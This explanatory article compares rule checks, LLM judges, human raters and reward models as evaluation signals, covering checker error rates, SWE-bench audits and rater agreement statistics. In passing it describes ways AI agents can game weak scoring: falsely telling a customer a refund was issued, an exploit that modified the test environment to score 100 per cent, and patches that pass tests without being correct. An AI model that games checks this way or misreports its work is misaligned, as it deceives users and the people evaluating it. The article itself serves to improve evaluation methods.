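# Rules, LLM judges, human raters and reward models as evaluation signals: cost, scale and use in training

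## What are the four kinds of score, and who produces each?

An evaluation signal is a score or verdict on something a language model has written or done. Developers collect them to compare versions of a model, find faults before and after release, and train the model further. Four kinds are widely used. A rule check is a fixed program that compares an output with a reference answer, a test suite or a required end state. An LLM judge is a second large language model (LLM) that scores or compares outputs by following written instructions, without being trained for that specific task. A human rater is a person who scores or compares outputs, whether a crowd worker, an expert or an ordinary user. A reward model is a model trained on people's past choices between answers that gives any new answer a single number. A label is one score or verdict from any of these sources on a single output or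 pair of outputs.

A shop's support assistant can illustrate all four kinds of score. A customer wants to return a $989.70 tablet and get the money back on a credit card. But the customer paid with a gift card, and the shop sends refunds only to the original means of payment or to a gift card already on the customer's profile. The assistant has to enter the refund correctly in the shop's records and explain to the customer why the money is not going to the credit card. These details come from a test case in *LedgerAgent* (2026), a paper on assistants that operate software tools.

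### Who sets the standard and who applies it

To check the refund by rule, a program opens the shop's order database after the conversation ends and tests whether it holds a return for that tablet, with the gift card as the destination. A programmer sets the standard by writing the test and the required end state, and a computer applies it. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) used this method to test customer-service assistants on retail and airline tasks. Its program compares the final database with a goal state that an annotator prepared, and searches the assistant's messages for required strings, such as the amount "54.04". A conversation scores 1 if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise.

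People make most of the judgements in such a check before anything is scored. Yao and colleagues rewrote the instructions for each simulated customer until only one end state could be correct, and ran every retail task more than 40 times to find remaining ambiguities. They also note that a score of 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for success, because an assistant could issue the return without asking the customer to confirm it, which breaks the shop's policy but leaves the database in the same state.

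The explanation to the customer has no single correct wording, so comparing strings is of little use. The shop can instead give an LLM judge the conversation and a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. For a refund task, Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* proposes criteria such as "Resolution was clearly explained" and "Agent showed empathy for customer's frustration". The prompt writer sets the criteria and the judge model applies them.

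Some prompts give their writer more control over the standard than others. *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) includes a judge prompt for a single rule, that an assistant must not open several replies with the same template. The prompt specifies that "I found the tablet order" and "I found the sneaker order" count as a repeat, but two replies that share only the first word "Please" do not. Other prompts are much less specific. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) reprints one from MT-Bench, an early test of chat models, that asks the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It doesn't rank these qualities, so the judge model's training determines their priority. *JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of subjectivity in LLM judges, cautions that a judge may weigh such qualities differently from one query to the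 next. Developers can also have a language model write the rubric. In an example from Lambert, a model receives a science question and a reference answer and produces between 7 and 20 weighted criteria for that question alone.

A human rater might compare two candidate replies to the tablet customer and choose the better one. Whoever commissioned the ratings supplies guidelines, which might, for example, put accuracy above friendliness. Guidelines can't cover every case, so raters also use their own idea of a good reply, and in doing so they partly set the standard. A customer who clicks a thumbs-down button has no guidelines and uses only their own standard.

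A reward model takes the customer's message and one reply, and returns a number, say 2.3. It usually gives no written explanation, according to *JudgeStealer* (2026). It learns from preference pairs rather than written criteria. Each pair consists of two answers to the same prompt and a record of which one a rater preferred. The standard therefore comes from past raters, many of whom may never have heard of this shop or its refund policy. If the shop begins to allow refunds to any card, a programmer can edit the rule and a prompt writer can edit the rubric the same day, but a reward model whose training pairs reflect the old policy must be retrained on new pairs.

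| Signal | Who sets the standard | Who or what applies it | Refund example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule check | The programmer, with whoever specifies the correct end state | A program | Does the record show $989.70 going to the gift card? |
| LLM judge | The prompt writer, and the judge model's training where the prompt leaves room | A prompted language model | Does the reply meet each criterion in the rubric? |
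| Human rater | The rater and the authors of the rating guidelines | The rater | Which of two replies is better? |
| Reward model | Past raters, through their recorded choices | A model trained on those choices | What number does this reply get? |

Anthropic's guide divides graders into code-based, model-based and human types. Code-based graders include string matches, software tests and checks of the end state. Model-based graders include rubric scoring, pairwise comparison and the consensus of several judges, among other methods. Human graders include expert review, crowdsourced judgement and spot checks. Because the types depend on who or what applies the standard, a reward model would count as model-based, but every model-based method Anthropic lists uses a judge. Raschka, who writes textbooks on building language models, divides evaluation into multiple-choice tests, verifiers, leaderboards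 and LLM judges. He also leaves out reward models, and remarks that developers usually use rewards internally. Both omissions make sense in guides to testing, but a comparison that includes training has to separate judges from reward models, because a judge follows written instructions and a reward model learns from recorded choices.

Anthropic's refund example uses several graders on a single conversation. Code checks that the ticket is resolved, the refund was processed, the assistant verified the customer's identity, and the conversation took no more than ten turns. A judge applies the rubric to the messages. Anthropic distinguishes the outcome (the final state of the shop's systems) from the transcript (the record of everything the assistant wrote and did). This distinction is useful because an assistant can write that a refund is on its way when the database contains none. A rater or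 reward model that receives only the text of the reply cannot detect this, and may give a courteous false promise a high score.

### Single outputs, pairs and reference answers

A label can apply to one output or compare several. Rule checks normally score one output at a time. According to *JudgeStealer*, judges and reward models can score a single answer, choose between two, or rank a longer list. A judge follows different prompt instructions for each of these tasks. A reward model always scores answers one by one, and comparing the scores gives the preference or ranking.

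A reward model's score means little on its own. In the most common design, which Lambert describes, the predicted probability that a rater would prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a probability of about 73 per cent.

Human raters can also either grade a single reply, for example from 1 to 5, or compare two replies on a scale that runs from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B. Some early work at Anthropic used an eight-point comparison scale, which has no midpoint and so rules out ties. Before training a reward model, developers usually discard the strength of the preference and keep only which reply the rater preferred.

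Lambert points out that a paired label is relative, so the preferred answer need not be correct. If both replies to the tablet customer promise a refund to the credit card, a rule check would fail both, but a rater may still prefer the more polite one, and that choice provides information about tone. A developer can easily convert single scores to pairs by matching a highly rated answer with a lower-rated one, or a correct answer with an incorrect one. Converting pairs to single scores is harder, because a record that A beat B does not show whether either was good enough to send.

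Some scoring uses a reference answer. For the rule check on the refund, the reference is the required state of the database. A software test often has no reference, because it can accept any program that behaves correctly. LLM judges can work with or without one. An example in OpenAI's *Graders*, the company's documentation for its scoring tools, gives the judge a reference and asks for a score of 1 for an exact match, 0.5 for a similar meaning and 0 otherwise. The judge then only has to compare two texts. Without a reference, it has to work out what a correct explanation of the refund would be, which is very difficult unless the prompt includes the shop's policy. A standard reward model receives only the prompt and the reply.

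### Two senses of learning from feedback

Saying that a system "learns from feedback" can mean that the scorer learned its standard from people's preferences, or that the scores are used to train the model that produced the outputs. Either can be true without the other.

The second sense usually involves reinforcement learning. The model in training, known as the policy, writes replies to a batch of prompts, often several replies to each. The chosen signal scores them. An algorithm then works out how to alter the policy's weights, the internal numbers that determine what it writes, so that high-scoring replies become more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Lambert gives the basic form of the step as

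Δθ ∝ Ψ ∇<sub>θ</sub> log π<sub>θ</sub>(a | s)

where θ stands for the weights, π<sub>θ</sub> for the policy, s for the prompt and a for the reply. The gradient term, ∇<sub>θ</sub> log π<sub>θ</sub>(a | s), is the direction of change that makes this reply more probable, and Ψ measures how good the reply was, commonly in relation to the average. If the policy writes eight replies to the tablet customer and only two lead to a refund on the gift card, the rule check gives those two a 1 and the rest a 0, and the update shifts the policy towards the two. The cycle then repeats with new replies, often for thousands of batches. In this basic form only the number enters the update, so a judge's written reasons have no effect on the policy.

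In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, a reward model learns from human preferences, and its scores then update the policy. RLHF's fame probably explains why people confuse learning to score from preferences with using scores for training. A rule check's scores can train a policy even though the check has learned nothing from anyone's preferences, and a reward model's scores need not train anything. For example, the shop could have its assistant draft five replies and send the one the reward model scores highest, without changing the assistant's weights. Lambert writes that when a chat application asks a user which of two answers is better, the company may train future models on the choice or only use it to compare existing ones. OpenAI's documentation lists string checks, Python programs and prompted judges for both testing and reinforcement learning, though the company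 is now withdrawing the tools it describes.

The LLM judge is hard to classify under the first sense. Nobody trained it on preferences about refunds, but its underlying language model has usually been trained with RLHF or a similar method, so general human preferences have indirectly shaped its verdicts.

### Where the categories overlap

Developers train some judges specifically for the job. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes judges that are fine-tuned (trained further) on collections of evaluation data, then trained by reinforcement learning to reason before they answer. The aim is to match human preferences more closely. If the shop fine-tuned its judge on a thousand replies its staff had graded, the judge's standard would come partly from the rubric and partly, as with a reward model, from those past grades. *JudgeProfile* recommends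 that people who train judges specify which qualities should take priority, as well as which answers raters preferred. A judge trained only on which answers raters preferred has to infer why they preferred them.

Some reward models now work like LLM judges. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to compare several candidate answers by reasoning in writing, then used its verdicts as the reward for a policy. The model's own training relied on verifiable rewards, whereas some reward models learn only from preference pairs. Lambert treats "generative reward model" and "LLM-as-a-judge" as two names for one technique. The data or instructions that determine how a system scores answers are more informative than the name its developers chose.

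Rule checks can include a model. *τ^2-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the successor to *τ-bench*, lets a task combine a database comparison with plain-language assertions such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue". Aggarwal and colleagues replaced a rule-based checker for mathematics with a language model because the checker was fragile when a correct answer was a matrix or a piecewise function in an unfamiliar notation. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rubric-based rewards in which a judge assesses each criterion and the training system combines the results into one number. The arithmetic is deterministic, but the total will still be wrong if the judge misreads the explanation of the refund.

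## When can a rule settle the matter, and how often is it wrong?

A rule can settle whether an output is right if someone can say beforehand what all right outputs have in common and a program can check for exactly that. The destination of the tablet refund meets both conditions, because only one entry in the shop's records is acceptable. The explanation to the customer meets neither, because it has no single correct wording. A rule that doesn't quite fit its task produces false negatives (good outputs that it fails) or false positives (bad outputs that it passes).

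Three kinds of rule check are common, and each depends on things that developers have to prepare.

| Check | What must exist beforehand | What the program compares |
|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | A correct reference answer, and an agreed place for the model to put its own | The model's final answer with the reference |
| Test suite | An environment in which the code runs, tests with expected results, and a task description that covers everything the tests require | The behaviour of the code with the expected results |
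| End-state check | A resettable copy of the database or computer, the required final state, and instructions that allow only one outcome | The state at the end with the required state |

### Answer checkers

Suppose a maths problem has the answer 1/2. The model writes out its working and puts its final answer in a box, as instructed. The checker first extracts the contents of the box. It then normalises them by removing differences that don't affect the value, such as extra spaces or alternative codes for the same fraction. Finally, it tests whether the result is equivalent to the reference answer. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) examines a checker that does this last step in three stages. It checks whether the two strings match exactly, then whether they are numbers that agree within a small tolerance, and then whether a computer algebra program can prove them equal. An answer of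 0.5 would fail the first stage and pass the second.

Faults in these steps mostly cause checkers to reject correct answers. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a small reasoning model answer each problem in a large maths dataset four times, and scored the answers with Prime Verifier, a checker that many developers use in training. They collected about 226,000 rejected responses that contained a boxed answer. Two language models then marked these again, and a response counted as correct only if both accepted it. By that standard, 87,000 of them, or 38.5 per cent, were correct. A manual review of 200 of these found one mistake.

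The most common cause of error was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, where the checker was designed for symbols only. The next was formatting, such as a missing space, and then notation, as when either the answer or the reference gives an interval and the other gives an inequality.

The 38.5 per cent is a share of the checker's rejections, not of all correct answers. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, and a checker rejects every wrong answer and 10 per cent of the right ones. It rejects 200 wrong answers and 80 right ones, so 29 per cent of its rejections are mistakes. If the model improves to 900 right answers, that share rises to 47 per cent, although the checker hasn't changed. Direct measurements of the share of correct answers that a checker rejects are lower than 38.5 per cent. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites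 10.4 per cent on a standard set of competition problems, with no false positives, and *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found an average of 14 per cent.

Xin measured wrongful rejections without a second marker. She rewrote each of 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change its value, then used the checkers to compare the rewrites with the originals, so any rejection must be an error. Four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of the rewrites, even though Xin scored each configuration only on the forms it is meant to handle. In the default configuration of Math-Verify, a library from the company Hugging Face, spaces and punctuation caused 93.0 per cent of the wrongful rejections. For example, it accepts one half written as a fraction but rejects the same fraction followed by a full stop. A second Math-Verify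 configuration gave a different result on 49.9 per cent of the rewrites, although that count includes forms that one of the two isn't meant to handle.

These percentages depend on the rewrites that Xin chose. Real models don't add stray full stops and line breaks at the same rate, so 53.8 per cent doesn't estimate how a checker performs in ordinary use. The spread is still a serious problem for comparisons, because two laboratories could mark identical answers differently, and papers almost never report their checker's configuration.

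The three-stage checker failed differently, returning no verdict on 12.7 per cent of the rewrites, often because it could not process an unreduced fraction such as 12/36. It accepted all the rest. If the scoring software records these failures as zeros, the model loses the point just as it would for a wrong answer, but the programmer needs to repair only the code that reads the answer, not the test of equivalence.

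The same checker also produced false positives of a very regular kind. Its numerical stage accepts an answer a for a reference r when

|a − r| / |r| ≤ 0.0001

An answer that is too large by one has a relative error of 1/r, where r is the reference, and this falls to 0.0001 when r reaches 10,000. Xin found that the checker rejected every such answer for references below 10,000 and accepted every one from 10,000 upwards. The average acceptance rate over all sizes was 16.0 per cent, which hides this threshold. For the $989.70 refund, the same tolerance would accept an error of nine cents. A tolerance suits measurements and rounded decimals, but counts and sums of money need an exact comparison.

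### Test suites

Two correct programs can share almost no lines, so developers usually judge code by running it. SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, takes its tasks from issues (fault reports) in 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the scoring. The model receives an issue and the code from before the repair, and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. A program applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen. One group fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved. The other group, regression tests, passes on the old code and should still pass, as a sign that the patch has broken nothing else. The patch succeeds only if it passes every test.

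Tests can only cover some of the situations in which people will use the code, so Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, call a patch "plausible" if it passes a given test suite and "correct" only if it behaves as intended in every situation. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of patches that are plausible but wrong. The task is to change how Django, a web framework, hands a database password to another program. The receiving function accepts only text, so if Django holds the password as a number, the patch has to convert it. The original test tries only the password "secret", so 25 patches pass without including the conversion.

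To find more such cases, Yu and colleagues had a language model write tests for code that the original suites never reached. They also had it write deliberately faulty patches, then new tests to catch any that passed. They ran the enlarged suites on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, taken from 30 leading coding agents. The new tests rejected 2,184 of these patches, or 19.8 per cent, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent.

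Wu and colleagues point out that extra tests can only reduce the number of patches that pass, and that some of the patches that then fail may be correct. Yu and colleagues found that their new tests were too strict on 53 of the 500 tasks because the tests required incidental details of the original developer's solution. They corrected those tests before calculating the 19.8 per cent figure. Leaving out the 53 tasks gives 15.2 per cent. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar exercise on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, in which only about half of the programs that passed the old tests and failed the new ones were wrong. The true figure could therefore be higher or lower than 19.8 per cent, since the enlarged test suites may still accept some incorrect patches and reject some correct ones.

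A developer who has no tests can ask a language model to write them, but the results have been mixed. Wu and colleagues report an experiment in which patches first had to pass model-generated tests. The benchmark's hidden tests then failed 21.8 per cent of the patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 33.0 per cent of those by GPT-4o. Both models are old, so the rates may not hold for current ones, but the likely reason for the failures applies to any model. If the patch and the tests rest on the same misreading of the issue, the tests will not expose it. Generated tests can also be too strict. In a study that Gupta and Joshi review, 61.9 per cent of the tests that a language model wrote to repair weak suites were defective and rejected the reference patch.

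The software that runs the tests can also be at fault. According to Wu and colleagues, one team altered the verdict on 79 patches for SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 SWE-bench tasks, by changing only the code that reads the test logs. An older collection of repair tasks for the PHP language used the patched interpreter to help judge its own tests. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent case of the same weakness, in which an exploit that solved no tasks scored 100 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and two other benchmarks because the tests ran in an environment that the patch could modify.

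### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench's tests come from real projects, where developers wrote them to check one particular change, so they can fail code that solves the same problem in another way. OpenAI tried to remove tasks with such tests in 2024. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and 500 that passed the review became SWE-bench Verified.

In February 2026 OpenAI reported on a second review of 138 of the 500 tasks. At least six experienced engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. The reviewers found material flaws in the tests or description of 82 tasks (59.4 per cent).

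In 35.5 per cent of the 138 tasks, the tests were overly strict, meaning that they enforced details a correct solution doesn't need. One task asks for type information to appear in the diagrams made by Pylint, a tool that inspects Python code. The developer who made the original change wrote a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests load it by that name, which the task description never mentions. A patch that produces correct diagrams with a function of any other name fails before any test runs.

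Another 18.8 per cent had underspecified prompts, with tests that required behaviour the description left out. One task from SymPy, an algebra library, is based on a change that resolved three issues, but its description covers only one. Models often fixed that issue correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1 per cent had assorted flaws.

OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. Unfair tests are one reason a model might keep failing a task, so the sample was bound to contain a higher share of them than the full benchmark, and the 59.4 per cent rate does not apply to SWE-bench Verified as a whole. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4 per cent of the full 500, but the audit did not cover the other 362. Choosing tasks by failure also makes low test coverage harder to find, because weak tests make a task easier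 to pass.

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied a less selective sample. It asked maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project, to review patches that had failed the SWE-bench tests. They found a wrongly rejected patch on only one of 27 issues. The sample is small, and the maintainers judged particular patches, whereas OpenAI's engineers asked whether any valid solution could fail the tests. Even so, the result suggests that unfair rejections are much less common across the benchmark than among the tasks OpenAI picked out.

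In February, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of similar design. In July 2026 it published an audit of that benchmark too, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, this time starting with all 731 public tasks. An automated filter used the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests to flag 286 tasks as possibly broken. The flagged tasks then had two parallel reviews. In one, AI agents inspected the code, ran tests and studied failed attempts, several times over, before a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4 per cent of the 731). In the other, five engineers judged each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1 per cent). OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark is broken, and has withdrawn its recommendation.

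Unlike the figure from February, this one describes the whole public part of a benchmark. It may be too low, because it assumes that the 445 tasks the filter did not flag are sound. The two reviews also disagreed about low coverage, the flaw in the Django password task. The engineers named it as the main problem in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1 per cent. Low coverage is probably the hardest flaw to notice, since a reviewer has to think of a test that nobody wrote. A few tasks had a misleading prompt that directed the model towards behaviour the tests would reject.

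A task can be very hard to solve and still have tests that accept a poor solution. SWE-Bench Pro is a difficult benchmark, but when Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 150 of its tasks, agents' scores fell by an average of 16.5 percentage points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

### Checks of the end state

An end-state check examines the shop's records, so an assistant cannot pass it by falsely promising a refund. Zhang and colleagues apply the same principle in Veritas, a system in which language models write checks automatically. They treat the state as decisive whenever it conflicts with the conversation.

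The method fails when the right action doesn't change the database. In one task from *τ-bench*, the customer-service benchmark by Yao and colleagues, a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. If the ticket is non-refundable, the assistant should look up the booking and refuse. The database then stays the same, and the task requires no particular words in the reply, so an assistant that does nothing also passes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a program ending every conversation immediately scores 38 per cent on the airline tasks and 6 per cent on the retail tasks. An assistant that scores 45 per cent on the airline tasks is therefore only 7 percentage points ahead of that program.

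A database comparison also misses steps required during the conversation, such as asking the customer to confirm a refund. Zhang and colleagues note that these requirements come from the company's policy rather than the task description, so a programmer who works only from the description will leave them out of the check.

End-state checks also reject good work when a task has several acceptable outcomes. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audits 150 failure verdicts from five benchmarks and finds 15.3 per cent of them wrong. In OSWorld, which sets tasks on a desktop computer, the checks rejected a valid alternative solution in 8 of 57 cases. WorkArena, which sets tasks in business software, also uses a program to check the end state, but none of its 24 audited failure verdicts was wrong. The difference suggests that careful design can keep false negatives rare, although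 24 cases are too few to rule them out. The audit covered only failure verdicts, so it does not measure how often these benchmarks pass bad work.

Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, examined passes as well as failures. Three experts read the full records of 496 tasks from four benchmarks for assistants that use software tools, and disagreed with 92 of the official verdicts, or 18.5 per cent. That figure covers both rule checks and LLM judges. For the rule checks, the causes included using wrong reference answers, requiring one sequence of steps, and searching for an exact string in the assistant's reply.

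### Does a rule give ground truth?

There is some justification for treating the results of rule checks as ground truth, the facts against which everything else is measured, although Vaghasiya and colleagues object that people often treat benchmark scores this way. A rule gives the same output the same verdict every time in a stable environment, and polite or confident wording doesn't affect a comparison of databases. When a programmer corrects an error in a rule, the correction applies to all later outputs. A pass is also very reliable in mathematics, where Huang and colleagues found that more than 99 per cent of the answers that rule-based checkers accepted were correct.

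But a rule applies only the criterion that someone wrote into it, which may not be the one they had in mind. This is true even of formal proofs, which are probably the strictest rule checks in use. Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can verify, establishes beyond reasonable doubt that a proof supports its formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the problem its author meant to pose. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks that found some statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove. Their survey also reports simpler errors in 11 per cent of the reference solutions for HumanEval, an early set of short programming problems.

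Sometimes the intended criterion is itself unclear. Wu and colleagues describe a study that compared the behaviour of 877 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests with that of the original developers' patches. Of these, 260 behaved differently on at least one input. The researchers inspected 77 of the 260 and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. They could not decide about the other 51 because the issue did not say what should happen where the two patches differed. A test could still pass or fail such a patch, but its author would have to choose the behaviour that the issue left open.

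Answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, but rules can also accept bad outputs, as in the Django task and the case of the do-nothing airline assistant. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of error depends more on what a check examines and who built it than on whether it is a rule or a model. A developer who wants to rely on a rule should therefore measure both kinds of error on outputs from the model in question.

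Even a sound rule may measure less than its users assume. METR asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects to review 296 patches by AI models, to see whether code that passes the tests is good enough for the project. After adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions, METR found that about half of the passing patches were not good enough. Some failed to resolve the issue or broke other code, which were real faults that the tests missed. Others had poor style, which the tests were never meant to detect. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to revise their work after criticism, so the proportion may be different today.

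The maintainers' decisions are not ground truth either. METR also gave them 47 patches that human developers had written and the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers, who were not told who had written the patches, approved only 68 per cent.

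## What do human raters measure, and how far do they agree?

Human raters partly apply their own standards, so two careful people can disagree about which reply to the tablet customer is better. One may care most about accuracy and the other about politeness or length. Two raters who agree can also both be wrong, so their agreement is evidence only that the labels are repeatable. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) argue that developers should treat rating as a form of measurement and check separately whether the labels are repeatable and whether they capture the intended quality.

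### How a paid rating is made

Rating starts with written guidelines. For *HelpSteer* (2023), a set of about 37,000 rated replies, Nvidia defined each quality to be scored and each level of the scale, and added worked examples. One manager of rating projects told Harvey and colleagues that guidelines that cover every case can become too long to use.

The rating screen determines what raters see and how they can answer. In an early Anthropic design that Lambert reproduces, the rater talks with the model, chooses between two candidate replies, and can add notes or a score for the whole conversation. On other screens, raters score a single reply. Designers also decide how much text each label covers. One researcher told Harvey and colleagues that her team, which was studying gender stereotypes in trial transcripts, labelled longer exchanges instead of single sentences. The team expected raters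 to agree more often this way, but could then not count how many times a stereotype recurred.

The next step is calibration, in which raters may have to pass a test and the developer studies the first labels to find out where raters understand the guidelines differently. Lambert describes a typical project with six weekly batches, in which the first weeks are mainly for calibration and the team discards a larger share of the early labels than of later ones.

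Many projects collect several independent ratings of each item and then combine them. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Nvidia used three to five raters for each pair of replies, averaged the three scores that were closest together, and rounded the result. It excluded a pair if those three scores were more than two points apart. Suppose four raters give scores of 1, 2, 2 and −2, where positive numbers favour the second reply. The label becomes 2, which doesn't show that one rater preferred the first reply. Other teams take a majority vote or have raters discuss an item until they agree.

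### Cohen's kappa

A simple percentage of agreement is misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters each pass or fail the same 100 replies:

| | Rater B passes | Rater B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A passes | 75 | 10 |
| Rater A fails | 10 | 5 |

They agree on 80 replies. But each of them passes 85 of the 100, so they would often agree even if they gave out their passes at random. Both would pass a reply with probability 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225, and both would fail it with probability 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, which makes 74.5 per cent agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the raters actually achieve:

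κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>) = (0.80 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.22

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and p<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

If both raters had passed 40 replies, both had failed another 40, and they had disagreed on the remaining 20, with each rater passing 10 of those, raw agreement would still be 80 per cent. But chance agreement would fall to 50 per cent, and kappa would rise to 0.60. A low kappa can therefore result from a set in which nearly every reply is good, as well as from careless raters.

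For scores on a scale, researchers often use weighted kappa, which penalises large gaps more than small ones. With the usual quadratic weights, a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one. Krippendorff's alpha is similar but can handle more than two raters. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 22 published measures and find no settled threshold for good agreement. By one convention, 0.4 to 0.6 is "moderate" and anything higher is "substantial".

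### Crowd workers and experts

For *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues had three communication experts and a varying number of crowd workers judge 200 conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another offered support. The raters answered 21 questions, such as how far the supporter validated the other person's emotions. The median weighted kappa was 0.58 between experts and 0.33 between the crowd and the experts' median rating. Experts agreed most on features they could point to in the text, such as practical advice, and much less on whether a reply communicated understanding.

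The crowd workers also gave higher ratings than the experts on average for 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation the supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive, but one crowd worker marked it as validating the other person's emotions. An hour of training did not bring one group of crowd workers up to the experts' level of agreement, and averaging the ratings of several crowd workers did not close the gap either.

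Pooling raters' labels helps more when the raters make different mistakes. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on German-language TikTok, crowd workers had an average kappa of 0.47 with one another. An expert who labelled 120 of the same items had an average kappa of 0.65 with individual crowd workers and 0.73 with their majority vote. Crowd workers' agreement with other coders can also be much lower. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that crowd workers given texts from 14 earlier papers had an average alpha of 0.199 with those papers' human coders.

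Experts are not always the right standard, though. On six questions, Kumar and colleagues could compare the crowd's and experts' ratings with those of the people who had received the support. The crowd agreed with the recipients more than the experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. They warn that the crowd and the recipients may both have rated generously, which would inflate their agreement. The shop could reasonably ask trained staff whether a reply states the refund policy correctly, and ask ordinary customers whether it sounds considerate.

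### Changing the question and the annotator

Developers often assume that people find it easier to compare two answers than to score one. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested this in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, with 33 computer science students and 720 conversations, each with two candidate replies. In one round the students scored each reply from 1 to 5, and in the other they chose the better reply and said how much better it was. Two students labelled each item, and the instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

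Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.48 for single scores and 0.43 for preferences, so comparing answers did not improve it. The format did change individual verdicts. Dsouza and Kovatchev converted each student's scores into preferences and found that they matched the student's direct choices only 60 per cent of the time, about as often as two different students agreed on the same pair of replies (59 per cent).

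Raters also disagreed on different items under the two formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if its two raters were at least three points apart, which happened on about 10 per cent of items with single scores and 13 per cent with preferences. The overlap between the two sets was only 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets. They conclude that few items are ambiguous under all conditions, and that difficulty depends more on task design. With only two raters per item, one careless answer can make an item look ambiguous, so chance probably explains some of the low overlap.

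They then replaced the students with small language models, and inferred each model's preference from the probability it assigned to each reply. Kappa was above 0.8 for most pairs of models, but the overlap between their ambiguous items and the students' was below 0.07. The models' agreement therefore gave almost no indication of where people would disagree. None of these models had more than 8 billion parameters, and larger ones might behave differently.

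When Dsouza and Kovatchev removed the ambiguous items, kappa rose to 0.70 for single scores and 0.72 for preferences, although the raters and their remaining answers were the same. Published figures often involve similar filtering. Nvidia reports a kappa of 0.706 for helpfulness in *HelpSteer2* (2024), after it removed raters who consistently disagreed with others and kept only the three closest of up to five ratings. A developer who hires similar raters should expect lower agreement before filtering the labels.

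### GDPval, an evaluation graded by experts

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used experts to grade work that has no single correct form, such as presentations, spreadsheets and legal documents. OpenAI's full benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, which take an expert about seven hours on average. For a subset of 220 tasks, graders from the task's occupation read the request and any reference files, then ranked unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a human expert. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Every model attempted each task three times, and three people graded each attempt.

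The team also trained a model to make the same comparisons, which allowed it to measure both kinds of agreement on the same work. A grade H was 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two graders was the average of

1 − |H<sub>1</sub> − H<sub>2</sub>|

so that a tie and a win counted as half agreement. By this measure two experts agreed 70.8 per cent of the time, and an expert and the automated grader 65.7 per cent.

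Neither figure is corrected for chance. If graders chose each side half the time and never declared a tie, they would agree 50 per cent of the time by chance, and the two results would correspond to kappas of about 0.42 and 0.31. An even split is a reasonable approximation for the best model in the study, Claude Opus 4.1, whose work won or tied in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. It is less suitable for weak models. Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement on weak models, which they explain by saying that graders can easily tell those models' work from a professional's. Graders will also agree more often by chance if the human wins almost every comparison.

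Experts could sometimes guess which model had done the work, so the comparisons were not perfectly blind. OpenAI's models used many em dashes, for example, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. The automated grader, based on GPT-5, agreed less with experts on work by OpenAI's stronger models. OpenAI still recommends human experts for this benchmark.

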